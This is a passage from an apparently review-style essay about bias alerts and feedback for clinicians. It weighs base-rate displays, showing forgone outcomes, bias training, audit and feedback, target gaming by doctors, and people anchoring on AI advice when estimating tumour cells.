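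None of these trials tested an alert based on a model of how its recipient learns from outcomes. The trial by Echterhoff and colleagues came closest to testing an intervention based on a fitted model of the decision-maker, but that model deals with the order of the reviewers' cases. The card-sorting program of Callaghan and colleagues did correct people's beliefs, but only about what the program had learnt from them.

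### Alternatives to a warning

A simpler option is to show everyone the relevant base rate when they decide, which requires no model of anyone's beliefs. This may be enough for people new to a decision. Most participants in Barron and colleagues' last experiment avoided the gamble after reading the odds. Showing the base rate seems to work less well for people who are also seeing outcomes. The students with the 130 buttons and the people in the experiment by Erev, Ert and colleagues could read the odds at any time, but both groups came to neglect rare events.

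Showing the information close to the decision probably matters. Public Citizen describes research on advertisements that warned of side effects. People who saw such an advertisement bought less shortly afterwards than people who had seen only the benefits, but they bought more when delivery was three months away. One explanation is that distant side effects seem unimportant, while the warning still makes the advertisement look trustworthy.

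Another approach is to show people the outcomes of the options they did not take, which helps those who have given up on a good option too soon. In an experiment that Barron and colleagues cite, people chose repeatedly between an option that always paid 10 points and one that always paid 11. The typical participant picked the better option in 81% of the first 100 rounds, and in 93% when they could also see what the other option would have paid.

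When losses are rare, the same information can do harm. Yechiam and colleagues cite several studies in which people neglected rare events even more after seeing the outcome of the option they had rejected. In their own experiment, the share of risky choices was 39% higher among students who saw the result of one random button from each area than among students who saw only their own results. A clinician who has forgotten a risk could therefore become even more complacent after seeing how declined livers did in other patients, because most of those patients would have done well.

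A third possibility is to train people to resist their biases. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors' views on anchoring, cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues. The trial found that cognitive forcing strategies, which are routines for stopping to consider alternatives, did not reduce biases in diagnosis. *BiasEye* (2024), which presents a tool for screening applicants, says that training can be very mentally demanding. The review of antibiotic programmes reports that the gains from education tend to fade.

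In the experiments on early warnings, a warning had a lasting effect only when people were making decisions, so Barron and colleagues propose training that combines warnings with role-playing and simulated choices. New transplant clinicians could practise on a series of invented offers that included the rare complication, before a long run of successes had led them to ignore it.

### Surveillance, blame and loss of judgement

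Clinicians often respond to unfavourable feedback by objecting that their patients are different or that the data are inadequate. Ivers and Foy accept that this distrust is sometimes justified, because audits often can't account properly for differences between patients. They propose letting clinicians check the data, discuss the result with peers and receive it from someone they trust. With a model-based alert, these steps would also let clinicians mention facts missing from the record.

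Feedback can also worsen burnout if people take it as a judgement of themselves rather than of a specific task. The usual advice is to include positive messages and concentrate on what to do next. People are especially likely to take alerts about bias personally, because a message like "You overreact to bad outcomes" describes the person. The same model could instead produce a message about the case, such as "this liver has travelled unusually far".

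Monitoring creates an incentive to look good. Ivers and Foy cite a study in which feedback led endoscopists to game their targets, and warn that care which is hard to measure, such as compassion, may be neglected. Programmes can track other outcomes to detect such harm, but few do. Keeping the results private would reduce the pressure, but might also reduce the benefit. In a trial in 25 Chinese hospitals, monthly meetings identified the doctors who prescribed the most antibiotics and asked them to justify departures from the guidelines. The antibiotic prescribing rate for children with upper respiratory infections fell from 82% to 40%, compared with 75% to 70% elsewhere. The programme also trained doctors and educated parents, so we don't know how much the scrutiny contributed.

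The last concern is that people will stop thinking for themselves. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. On average, they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the system's, and relied on it more under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the two estimates are equally accurate, but it shows a loss of judgement if people move just as far when the advice is wrong.

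Noti and Chen asked people for their own estimate first, which at least preserves a record of what they thought before seeing the advice. As another safeguard, Ivers and Foy suggest discussing the feedback when no patient is waiting. That gives clinicians time to question it, but a clinician who has just overreacted to a failed graft might decline several good livers before the next meeting.
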